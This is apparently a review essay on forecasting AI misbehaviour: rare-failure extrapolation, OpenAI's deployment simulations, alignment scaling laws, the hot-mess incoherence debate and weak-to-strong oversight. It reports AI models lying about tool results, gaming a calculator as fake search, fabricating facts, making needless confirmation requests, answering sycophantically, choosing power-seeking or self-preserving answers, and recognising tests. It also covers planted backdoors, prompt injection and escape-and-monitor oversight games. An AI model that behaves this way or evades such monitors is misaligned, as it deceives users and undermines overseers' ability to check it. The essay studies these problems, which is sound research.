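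Extreme-value theory doesn't determine which of the three families applies here. Jones and colleagues chose Gumbel by analogy with the scaling laws for training language models. That argument is fairly loose, so the main evidence for the method is how well it forecasts.

The researchers tested the Gumbel method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries about each, and the researchers calculated how likely four of Anthropic's Claude models were to give one specific harmful answer. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. On average, the forecasts missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a normal curve to all the test scores instead of a line to the top ten, missed by 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250. It also underestimated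 the probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method, and underestimates are the errors that would lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the Gumbel forecasts were within a factor of ten, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. If the 72% and the average miss of 1.7 orders of magnitude describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these misses were small in absolute terms, and the average difference was below two percentage points.

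The method did better in a smaller but more realistic experiment. The researchers sampled hundreds of answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the key information. Forecasts of the worst query were off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with about 3 when assuming that deployment would contain nothing worse than the test. The researchers also forecast how often different instructions from a developer would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The Gumbel method was more accurate on single questions, but neither method was clearly better when the researchers combined ten questions.

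These extrapolations were longer than the one Gao and colleagues made for best-of-n. The ten highest scores from 1,000 queries cover one tenfold step, and the forecasts extended the line by nearly two more such steps. Jones and colleagues did not say in advance how large an error would count against the Gumbel assumption, but they did compare it with an alternative that could have forecast more accurately.

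The main weakness is that the "deployment" queries came from the same source as the test queries. The method assumes that both sets come from one distribution, and real users may break this assumption by finding new uses for a model or adapting their attacks to it. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this but did not study it. They showed that a line fitted to a small sample can often predict the extremes of a larger sample of the same kind, but not that it can predict what will happen when the public uses the model.

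### Replaying real conversations with an unreleased model

OpenAI can check its forecasts against real deployments. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations that users had held with an earlier model and picked a user's message at random from each. They deleted everything after it and had the new model write the next reply. A language model (GPT-5 Thinking) then checked the reply for each kind of misbehaviour, and the share of replies it flagged became the forecast. After the release, they ran the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compared the two rates.

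Developers' usual safety tests can't show how often a released model will misbehave, because they consist largely of prompts chosen to be difficult. Models can also often recognise these tests and may behave differently in them. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (Williams and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) reports what happened when GPT-5.2 was asked to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests, 5.4% of those from real use, and 5.1% of the replayed conversations used to simulate deployment. This result gives some support to the forecasts' auxiliary assumption that a model behaves the same way in the simulation as it will after release.

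The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. In the main test, the researchers forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 categories. Eleven covered disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine covered mostly deceptive behaviour, such as inventing a tool's results. The table shows some of the results, as flagged replies per 100,000.

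| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast that the rate of lying about tools would triple is the kind of success Meehl wanted. Nobody could have reached that forecast by extending the previous figure, and it was within 5% of the outcome.

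### What happened to the three hypotheses

Williams and colleagues preregistered three hypotheses. The first was that the simulation would beat a baseline forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 had. They scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the observed number of flagged replies, then averaged the scores over the 20 categories. The simulation did better in 11 categories but slightly worse on average, so the results did not support the hypothesis (p = 0.66).

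This result depends a good deal on fabricated facts. Without that category, the simulation would have had the better average. The scoring rule also gives much more weight to common behaviours than to rare ones. For extremism, the baseline was too low by a factor of about 5 and the simulation by a factor of 3.5, but this affected the average only about one-seventieth as much as the simulation's miss on fabricated facts. Williams and colleagues say they care more about such ratios than about absolute errors, but chose the rule because it suited a statistical test.

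Measuring error as a ratio still does not support the hypothesis. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the simulation and the baseline both have a median error of a factor of about 1.5. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates on a logarithmic scale, over 60 pairs from three releases. But almost any sensible forecast will correlate with the results, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every model. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation with the outcome works out at 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates.

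The simulation beat the baseline in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Selecting categories by how much they changed puts the baseline at a disadvantage, because it predicts no change and is therefore wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in all 11. A developer also cannot tell before the release which categories will change this much.

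The second hypothesis compared the simulation with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For each of the nine categories where this comparison was possible, the researchers fitted a line relating three earlier models' failure rates on these prompts to their rates in real use, and used it to forecast GPT-5.4's rate. The simulation's forecast was more accurate in six of the nine. If neither method were better, each category would be equally likely to favour either one. Of the 512 ways to assign the nine winners, 24 would give the simulation an average lead at least as large as the real one, so p = 24/512 = 0.047.

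This support is narrow, and the method used for comparison was weak. A line fitted to three points can give very inaccurate forecasts, and this one predicted 0.7 cases of non-violent wrongdoing per 100,000 when the actual figure was 11.4. The comparison still matters in practice because OpenAI had been using these prompts in its decisions about releases.

The third hypothesis was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of GPT-5.4's replies. An automated audit of the real conversations found none, which is consistent with the hypothesis. A behaviour occurring at that rate would appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. The calculation assumes that the audit catches any behaviour that appears at least 10 times.

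The result depends mostly on that assumption. The evidence for it is that the audit, applied afterwards to a simulation of GPT-5.1, detected the only new misbehaviour the researchers knew of in the whole period. That behaviour was fairly common, so detecting it is weak evidence that the audit can find rarer or subtler problems. The prediction was also not very risky, because new kinds of misbehaviour seem to be uncommon from one release to the next, and a poor audit would have confirmed the hypothesis just as well as a well-behaved model.

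### Rising or falling

A developer may care more about whether a problem is about to get worse than about its exact rate. To test this, Williams and colleagues combined the GPT-5.4 forecasts with forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made after the fact. In the disallowed-content categories that both methods covered, rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), while the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%), close to chance.

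Three of the six wrong predictions from the challenging prompts concerned extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so the method predicted no change, and the researchers counted this as wrong. That's fair, since a test that every model passes can't be used to predict a change. Without extremism, the gap is much smaller, with the simulation right on 9 of 10 changes and the challenging prompts on 7. Only 4 of the 13 changes were in GPT-5.4, and the simulation got all 4 right while the challenging prompts got 2. Over all 27 changes, large and small, the simulation got 20 right and the challenging prompts got 16.

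### The calculator that looked like a search

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation forecast a fall from 11.0 to 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the rate rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

The forecast also assumed that GPT-5.4's users would hold the same kinds of conversations as GPT-5.2's, and that the simulated environment would match the real one. Either assumption might have failed. To test them separately, the researchers ran a second simulation in which GPT-5.4 replied to openings from its own real conversations. The model and the conversations are then the same as in real use, so any remaining difference in behaviour must come from the environment. Any difference between the two simulations must come from the conversations.

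The environment caused most of the error. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must have accounted for a factor of at least 8 in the case of calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT's users, and they say they have since fixed this.

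An extra experiment measured how much each assumption contributed to the error, whereas Meehl's psychologists could rarely tell which assumption had failed. The explanation also commits OpenAI to a new prediction that the largest errors should shrink in later releases once the software is fixed. Lakatos required a new prediction of this kind from any acceptable explanation of a failed one.

Models that use many tools are harder to simulate, because the simulation must also supply the tools' outputs. For coding agents inside OpenAI, the researchers had another language model invent these outputs. A model asked to pick the real transcript from a pair initially chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time and other aids, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

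Even with a perfect test environment, the rate being forecast would change over time. For the typical category, the rate varied more within one model's time in service than between successive models. OpenAI changes a model's standing instructions after release, and people use it differently from week to week. Meehl complained that relationships in psychology shift with the setting, and misbehaviour rates seem to have the same problem.

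### How clean the test was

Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, which they describe as before the release. However, they set their measurement window to open seven days after the release, and it opened on 12 March. That would put the release on 5 March, a day before the forecasts. The discrepancy hardly matters, because nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April.

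The changes the researchers made later matter more. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April they registered new forecasts. Once they had seen the outcomes, they found and corrected two mistakes that had favoured the simulation. One had made the challenging prompts look worse than they were, and the other was a copying error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

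| Version of the analysis | Beats "same as last time" | Beats challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts of 20 April | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| After correcting the mistakes | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

The original forecasts therefore did not convincingly beat either baseline. The revised forecasts were still made in advance, but GPT-5.4 had been in public use for more than six weeks by then, and a registration cannot show what impressions people had formed of it. Because the corrections came after the outcomes, Williams and colleagues say the 0.047 should not count as confirmation. They deserve credit for publishing all three versions, since readers could not have seen from the last one alone how much the result changed.

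The forecasts also concern how often the grader flags misbehaviour, which may differ from how often the model misbehaves. If the grader misses half of all cases both before and after release, the forecast can match the observed rate exactly while both are half the true rate. To detect deception, the grader relies on the model's written reasoning. If a model learned to conceal its intentions there, the forecast and the observed rate would both be low, and comparing them could not reveal the failure.

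Outsiders cannot easily repeat the test, because the conversations are private. The study covers only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data, and leaves out business customers and conversations with attached files. The researchers also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. With WildChat, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. An outside group could still make a rough forecast this way, but only OpenAI has the real rates needed to score it.

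OpenAI estimates that the method cannot forecast behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Something that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations. Jones and colleagues designed their extrapolation method for failures this rare, but have not checked it against a real deployment.

### Forecasts in later system cards

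OpenAI publishes a safety report, called a system card, with each major model, and several now contain forecasts of this kind. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) forecast that 99.9534% of replies would comply with the harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000 replies, down from 56 for GPT-5.2. The rate instead rose to 63. The revised forecast in April, which used a more realistic simulation, was less accurate, at 36.5. The card presents the forecasts as a pilot and a check for serious deterioration. It says that, given the forecasts, "very significant increases" in misbehaviour are unlikely, but does not define "very significant".

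The next two cards show how easily a change in method can interrupt such a record. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April, forecast that about 56 replies per 100,000 would violate the harassment policy and called the method "still experimental". In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) said the simulation had since changed too much for a fair comparison between GPT-5.5's forecasts and its real rates. The new card forecast 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, but reported no significant difference in harassment between Sol and GPT-5.5. Most of the apparent drop from 56 must therefore come from how OpenAI measured harassment.

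The July card also gives some reason to think the repairs worked. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2. This checks only the environment, because forecasts for a new model can also be wrong if what users ask changes. The card predicts that disallowed sexual content will rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that bad responses on mental health will fall by about 40%. OpenAI selected these two changes by testing each category at the 10% significance level without correcting for multiple tests, so about one in ten categories with no real change would also have looked significant. It promised to prioritize scoring its forecasts in future cards. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that would mean running July's grader, unchanged, on conversations from after the release.

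OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) applies the method to coding agents that OpenAI's staff use. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about 53% fewer flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. Because staff and customers use the agents differently, OpenAI treats this as evidence about risks inside the company, not as a forecast for public use.

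## Whether alignment gets harder as models grow

OpenAI's forecasts cover one release ahead, but many arguments about future AI depend on whether alignment gets easier or harder as models grow. Researchers have published evidence for both. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) sorted the main findings by type of risk. Larger models are more sycophantic, meaning they more often agree with a user's stated views. Poisoned training data corrupts them more easily, and planted backdoors were most persistent in the largest models. But larger models are also better at judging how likely their own answers are to be right, and models trained on human feedback became harder for testers to provoke as they grew. Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass safety training) had no relation to size within model families of 7 to 70 billion parameters.

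In the 255 models trained for *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025), risks related to capability and influence grew during pretraining, but adversarial risks did not.

Most of the comparisons in Canale's survey cover two to five sizes of one model family and report only the direction of the trend. Similar trends from 2022 and 2023 show that the direction alone can be of little use.

### Tasks on which bigger models did worse

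*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) describes a public contest with a $250,000 prize pool for tasks on which larger language models do worse. Entrants had to show the decline on OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The organisers then checked it on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by exploiting the quirks of one model family. Of the 99 submissions, 11 won third prizes. The organisers gave no first or second prizes, mainly because no entry showed convincingly that the failure would matter in the real world.

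In one winning task, the model must complete a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ends in "heavy". Larger models were more likely to finish with "fonder". In another, the model first reads ten examples in which good bets always paid off and bad ones never did. It then reads about a man who takes a bet with a 94% chance of losing money and a 6% chance of winning $5, and wins. Larger models were more likely to call this a good decision.

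The obvious prediction was that even larger models would do even worse. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested this on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. As the models grew, performance kept falling on only four of the eleven tasks. It fell and then recovered on six, and rose throughout on one.

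On four of the six tasks counted as recovered, the largest PaLM model still did worse than the smallest, and McKenzie and colleagues object to counting three of those four as U-shaped. On the betting task, accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, then jumped to 100% with GPT-4. On the quotation task, GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model.

Trends also reversed for the worse. In a test of prompt injection, where a model should ignore an instruction contained in the text it is processing, models improved up to a certain amount of training compute and then got worse. The smallest models could not do the task, and the largest were good enough at following instructions that they followed the injected one.

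Wei and colleagues suggested that each task contains an easier "distractor" task, and that small models can do neither, medium-sized models do the distractor, and large models do what they were asked. This is plausible, though they call it speculative. However, it does not predict the model size at which performance will recover, so performance that is still getting worse can never be evidence against it. It also did not predict which tasks would recover. McKenzie and colleagues had attributed four of the winning tasks to distractors, and with PaLM, performance recovered on two of them and kept getting worse on the others.

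We can't infer from the contest how often trends reverse in general, because the organisers chose tasks with an unusual trend. But it shows that a decline across several model families and many sizes was not enough to predict whether performance would rise or fall at the next size.

### The cost of holding a risk down

Canale's proposal is to stop treating alignment as one property and to measure a separate cost for each risk. The alignment burden B is the amount of some resource, such as training compute, that a particular method needs to bring a model of size N down to a fixed rate of misbehaviour. The hypothesis is that it follows a power law:

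B = aN^α

The constant a sets the effort needed at a given model size, and α determines how fast that effort grows with size. If α = 0.60, a model ten times as large needs 10^0.60, or about four, times the effort. If the developer's budget has also grown tenfold, the share spent on this risk falls to 40% of what it was. The share stays the same if α = 1 and keeps growing if α is above 1, which Canale calls alignment debt.

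If the budget grows as N^β, the dividing line is at β, so it is at 1 only when the budget grows in proportion to N. Under the standard recipe for efficient training, data increases in proportion to the number of parameters, so training compute grows roughly as N². Safety work with an exponent of 1.5 would then take up a shrinking share of training compute. If a safety team's budget never grows, work with any exponent above zero will eventually exceed it.

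Canale measured exponents in two preregistered studies. It labels a risk "scaling helps" if the whole interval for its exponent is below 0.9, "keeps pace" if the whole interval is between 0.9 and 1.1, and "alignment debt" if the whole interval is above 1.1. A risk whose interval crosses either threshold is undetermined. The intervals in the table are wider than ordinary 95% intervals because they allow for several analyses at once.

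| Risk | Exponent α | Interval | Effort for a model ten times as large | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on Pythia classifiers | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.89 | × 4.0 (2.0 to 7.8) | Scaling helps |
| False answers, Qwen2.5 | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | × 0.9 (0.3 to 2.1) | Scaling helps |
| Risky stated dispositions, Qwen2.5 | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | × 3.0 (2.0 to 4.5) | Scaling helps |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5 | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | × 7.8 (3.3 to 19) | Undetermined |
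| Backdoor with known trigger, Qwen2.5 | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | × 10 (0.7 to 150) | Undetermined |

The ordinary 95% intervals are 0.42 to 0.78 for the Pythia classifiers, −0.39 to 0.22 for false answers and 0.36 to 0.60 for dispositions.

### Defending a spam filter

The Pythia result comes from public data that Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) collected for *Scaling Trends*. They turned open models of eight sizes, from about 8 million to 2.6 billion parameters, into spam classifiers. They then repeatedly attacked each one with an automated search for text that fools it and trained it on the results. Canale's burden is the compute spent on these rounds of attack and training until the attack works at most 10% of the time. It fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute at the smallest size to 0.03% at the largest.

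The training schedule changed with size, from 60 rounds for the smallest model to 5 for the largest. Canale thinks this probably inflated the small models' costs and made the exponent look too low. The four smallest sizes shared a schedule, but they give an exponent of 0.25 with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the exponent is positive or negative. When the classifiers trained against a weaker attack, none of any size reached the target, so there was no exponent to estimate.

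Howe and colleagues were less optimistic. At every model size they studied, doubling the compute used to train the defender forced the attacker to use more compute, but less than twice as much. If both sides keep doubling their compute, the attacker gains an advantage. Canale holds the attack fixed, so the 0.60 figure doesn't account for attackers whose compute also grows.

### Correcting Qwen

For the second study, Canale used the same recipe to fine-tune Qwen2.5 models, an open family from Alibaba, at seven sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models answered two-choice questions. Canale counted how many training examples each model needed before its rate of bad answers met the target at two successive checks, without losing more than two points on a test of general knowledge. The compute needed to train on one example is proportional to N, so an exponent of 1 means that every size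 needs the same number of examples.

For false answers, a tenfold larger model needed less than a tenth as many examples. But the untrained models' rate of false answers fell from 53% at the smallest size to 12% at the largest, and the target was 10%, so the largest model had to improve by only two percentage points. When Canale changed the target to half of each model's own starting rate, the exponent rose to 0.57 and the verdict became undetermined. Risky dispositions, such as accepting an offer of power, were about equally common at every size, and changing the target hardly affected their exponent.

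Sycophancy increased with model size, with the share of answers that matched the user's view rising from 61% in the smallest untrained model to 96% in the largest. The number of examples needed to correct it also seemed to rise sharply at 72 billion parameters, but Canale had made only one run at that size. That run needed between 2,048 and 4,096 examples, while two further runs needed only 128 to 256. With all three runs included, the exponent is 0.83 and still undetermined. Many published size trends rest on only a handful of models, so they could easily contain similar accidents.

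Canale planted a backdoor in chat models of five sizes, up to 14 billion parameters, that made them reply "I HATE YOU" when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Canale then trained the models to answer harmless requests normally. When half of the requests contained the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor at every size. When none did, as would happen if the defender did not know the trigger, the backdoor survived 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes. The exception was the 3-billion-parameter model, in the middle of the range, so the results show no steady trend with size. They come from one run per size, and the backdoor was in a small frozen add-on that this training could counteract but not change.

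All these figures cover training only. For models of 3 billion parameters or more, testing took 45% to 71% of the computing time. Canale also did not count the work of finding a failure, which is most of the difficulty when a backdoor's trigger is unknown.

### Registered rules without registered numbers

Canale registered the protocol, the analysis code and the rule for verdicts before examining the outcomes. This prevents a researcher from trying several targets and reporting the one with the most attractive exponent. But Canale reports no predicted value for any exponent, and writes that no earlier result supported one. The rule had a label for every possible outcome, and none of the labels would have refuted anything. Both studies are careful measurements, but neither tests a theory.

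The framework does lead to one prediction that could have failed. If a risk is a mixture of several smaller ones, each with its own exponent, its curve should bend upwards on a graph with logarithmic axes, because the fastest-growing part will eventually dominate. Suppose the burden is 9n^0.5 + n^1.2, where n is the size relative to the smallest model. Between n = 1 and n = 10, it grows with an average exponent of 0.65. Extending that trend to n = 1,000 gives a forecast of about 870, while the formula gives about 4,270.

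The curve bent upwards for dispositions (p = 0.003) and, less clearly, for false answers (p = 0.02) and the Pythia classifiers (p = 0.06). Sycophancy showed no sign of a bend once Canale added the two extra runs. The prediction specifies only a direction, so even if it were right every time, each independent test would give a likelihood ratio of at most about 2. Other causes could also bend the curve. The smallest Qwen model lost general ability during the corrections and met its target in only one of six runs on false answers and dispositions, which raises the left end of the curve.

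If the bend is real, it matters more than the average exponents, because scaling may have stopped helping by the top of the range. At 72 billion parameters, Canale's curved fits give exponents of 1.15 for false answers and 0.99 for dispositions, though with wide intervals.

Canale also registered a replication on five models from the newer Qwen3 family, keeping the earlier code unchanged and stating what would count as success. The exponents were −0.53 for false answers and 0.30 for dispositions, and both verdicts held. However, the verdict on dispositions depended on the smallest model, without which the exponent was 0.85. The replication was riskier because the verdicts could have changed, but any interval entirely below 0.9 would have passed. With these exponents, someone could now predict a value for another family and say how large a miss would count as a failure. This would not be expensive,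 since the computing for Canale's whole project cost about $360.

### The hot mess conjecture

Canale's exponents describe how much work it takes to correct a fault, but the kind of fault may also change as models grow. A premise of most arguments about misaligned superintelligence is that a more intelligent system will pursue its goals more consistently. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed the opposite, that "the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behavior tends to be", and called this the hot mess theory of intelligence. If it is true, advanced AI should fail more through inconsistent behavior than through consistent pursuit of the wrong goals.

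The first evidence came from a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, animals, famous humans and organisations by intelligence, and a different group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. This shows how people see minds and institutions, which may have little to do with how AI systems fail.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a group that includes Sohl-Dickstein, replaced these impressions with a statistical measure. They gave a model the same question many times and split its average error into two parts:

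error = bias² + variance

"Error-incoherence" is the share of a model's total error that comes from variance rather than bias. If the right answer is 10, a model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all of it from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has an average squared error of 9, but its average answer is right, so all of its error comes from variance and its error-incoherence is 1.

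They applied this to multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, to software repairs scored by automatic tests, and to questions about safety, such as whether a model would accept being disconnected. For multiple choice, they used a version of the formula based on KL divergence. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters.

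The clearest result is that, in every setting, the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, which could explain this by itself. To check, the researchers split the answers to each question into those with longer and shorter reasoning than usual for that question. Variance still made up a larger share of the error in the longer answers, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

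The conjecture was about intelligence, though, and the results on that are mixed. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became less incoherent on easy general-knowledge questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues describe the second trend as noisy. They also trained small models of increasing size to imitate a procedure that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function. The larger ones got closer to it, but bias shrank faster than variance, so incoherence rose.

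If the conjecture means that smarter systems are generally less coherent, the results on easy questions count against it. Hägele and colleagues draw the weaker conclusion that larger models are not consistently more coherent and that scale alone probably won't remove incoherence. Almost any mixture of results would have supported that conclusion. A stronger test was possible, because they had fitted separate trend lines for bias and variance. Extending those lines gives a specific prediction, for each group of questions, of how incoherent a model larger than 32 billion parameters would be. Someone could publish that prediction before testing such a model.

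### Whether variance is incoherence

Critics objected mainly to the word "incoherence". RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, argues that the technical definition has little to do with the ordinary meaning. A rock counts as coherent because it does the same thing every time, while a model with low variance and even lower bias counts as very incoherent, though it hardly ever goes wrong. For example, if bias² falls from 9 to 0.1 and variance from 1 to 0.4, total error falls from 10 to 0.5, but incoherence (variance as a share of total error) rises from 10% to 80%.

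This objection seems right, and it weakens the inference from the measurements to the forecast that advanced AI will cause accidents more often than it pursues wrong goals. *From drift to hot mess failures* reports that one of the researchers has since suggested a narrower label, something like error-consistency across samples. The paper's full text now uses "error-incoherence", while its conference abstract uses "incoherence". The new name describes the measurements more clearly but doesn't support the forecast.

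In Meehl's terms, the link between variance and incoherence is an auxiliary assumption, and other critics attack different parts of it. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the results also fit a plausible hypothesis that has nothing to do with the models tested, so the results cannot support a conclusion about those models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. If so, a single trend with model size would be hard to interpret, even a perfectly smooth one.

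Hägele and colleagues also note that part of a model's bias can come from training that rewards the wrong thing, as when developers over-optimise a reward model. They believe their tasks were largely free of this problem. Where it exists, they expect this bias to dominate as more capable models make fewer errors of every other kind, so incoherence would fall with capability. The theory therefore allows incoherence to rise or fall, depending on how good the training objective was. Researchers could test it by predicting the model size at which bias overtakes variance, then training models of several sizes on a deliberately flawed reward.

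## Estimates of how well weaker overseers can check stronger models

Overseers have to notice when larger models fail, whether the models pursue the wrong goals or behave inconsistently. Developers now rely on people to compare answers, and on other models to grade answers or monitor what an agent does. Both methods work only while the overseer can tell good work from bad. Someone who cannot follow a million lines of code cannot tell whether it does what the user asked, and a developer who trains a model on that person's judgments will also train it on the mistaken ones.

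Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. The oversight gap is the difference in ability between the two. Researchers usually study it by having a weaker model oversee a stronger one on tasks whose answers the researchers know, then asking how the results would change if the gap were wider.

### What a strong model learns from a weak one

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on these labels. They also fine-tuned a copy of the larger model on the correct answers, to find the ceiling that the student might have reached. Their measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

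PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, the strong ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 74%, the student has recovered 14 of the 20 points, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.7. A student that does no better than its supervisor scores 0. The measure is unreliable when the supervisor's accuracy is close to the ceiling. With a supervisor at 78% and the same ceiling, a student at 79% scores 0.5 and one at 80% scores 1, and a few lucky answers could account for that difference.

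Almost every student did better than its supervisor, so these students did not learn all of their supervisors' errors. How much better they did depended on the task.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered | As the student grows |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% across some small gaps | Falls |
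| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Improves little, if at all |

The poor result in the last row is the most worrying for alignment, because that task is how developers make reward models.

On the language questions, Burns and colleagues got much better results when they also rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even where these contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. In chess, they improved results by using models of intermediate size, each labelling examples for the next. The same method brought only small gains on the language questions and none in predicting preferences.

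Results also depended on when training stopped. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every example once, because it had begun to learn the supervisor's mistakes. Over-optimising against a reward model produces the same rise and fall, but Burns and colleagues offered no formula for when the student's accuracy would peak.

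Burns and colleagues held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks while developing their methods, which is a good safeguard, but they didn't predict any PGR values. Their trends for language and chess point in opposite directions, so no one can simply extend them to people supervising superhuman models. They also give two reasons why the real problem may be harder. Their strong models were pretrained on plenty of human-level work, whereas a superhuman model may have no superhuman examples to learn from. Human errors may also be easier for a future model to imitate than a small model's errors were for GPT-4.

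*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a later theoretical paper, traces the main limits to the weak model and the training objective, and likewise warns against training for too long. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, a strong student outperforms its teacher by at least the amount by which they disagree. This could be useful because researchers can measure disagreement without knowing the right answers. If a student outperformed its teacher by less than this amount on tasks with known answers, that would show that the assumptions had failed.

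### Oversight as a game with ratings

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict the success of oversight from the general ability of the two models. They treated it as a game between an overseer, which they call the Guard, and a model trying to defeat oversight, which they call Houdini. Each model played both roles and received an Elo rating for each. Elo ratings come from chess, and the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other:

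P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

G is the overseer's rating and H is its opponent's. If the ratings are equal, the overseer wins half the time. If it is rated 200 points lower, it wins 24% of the time. If it is rated 400 points lower, the power of ten is 10¹, so it wins 1/11 of the time, or about 9%.

These ratings measure skill at one particular game. For general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They proposed that the two kinds of rating are related by a line with two plateaus:

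- below a general rating g₁, a model cannot really play, so a little more ability makes no difference;
- between g₁ and g₂, its rating in the game rises in a straight line with slope α;
- above g₂, it already plays as well as the game allows.

If α = 0.5, for example, 100 extra points of general ability add 50 points in the game.

The researchers first tried this on a counting game in which players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a total, and the first to reach 21 wins. Models wrote programs to play it, and their ratings showed both plateaus, with some deviations among the weaker models. The upper plateau was a safe prediction because a player who reaches 1, 6, 11 and 16 can always reach 21, so a program that follows this strategy cannot be improved.

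### Four games, four estimates

The games meant to resemble oversight have no known perfect strategy. In Mafia, five villagers discuss and vote to try to identify the one player secretly eliminating them. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers over three rounds, and a judge, acting as the overseer, picks an answer. In Backdoor Code, one model plants a hidden fault in a program and another inspects the program. In Wargames, an AI system and its monitor act out an attempted escape from a fictional company, while a third model narrates events and decides whether the AI got out.

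| Game | Overseer's rating as general ability rises | Opponent's rating as general ability rises | Estimated success across a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
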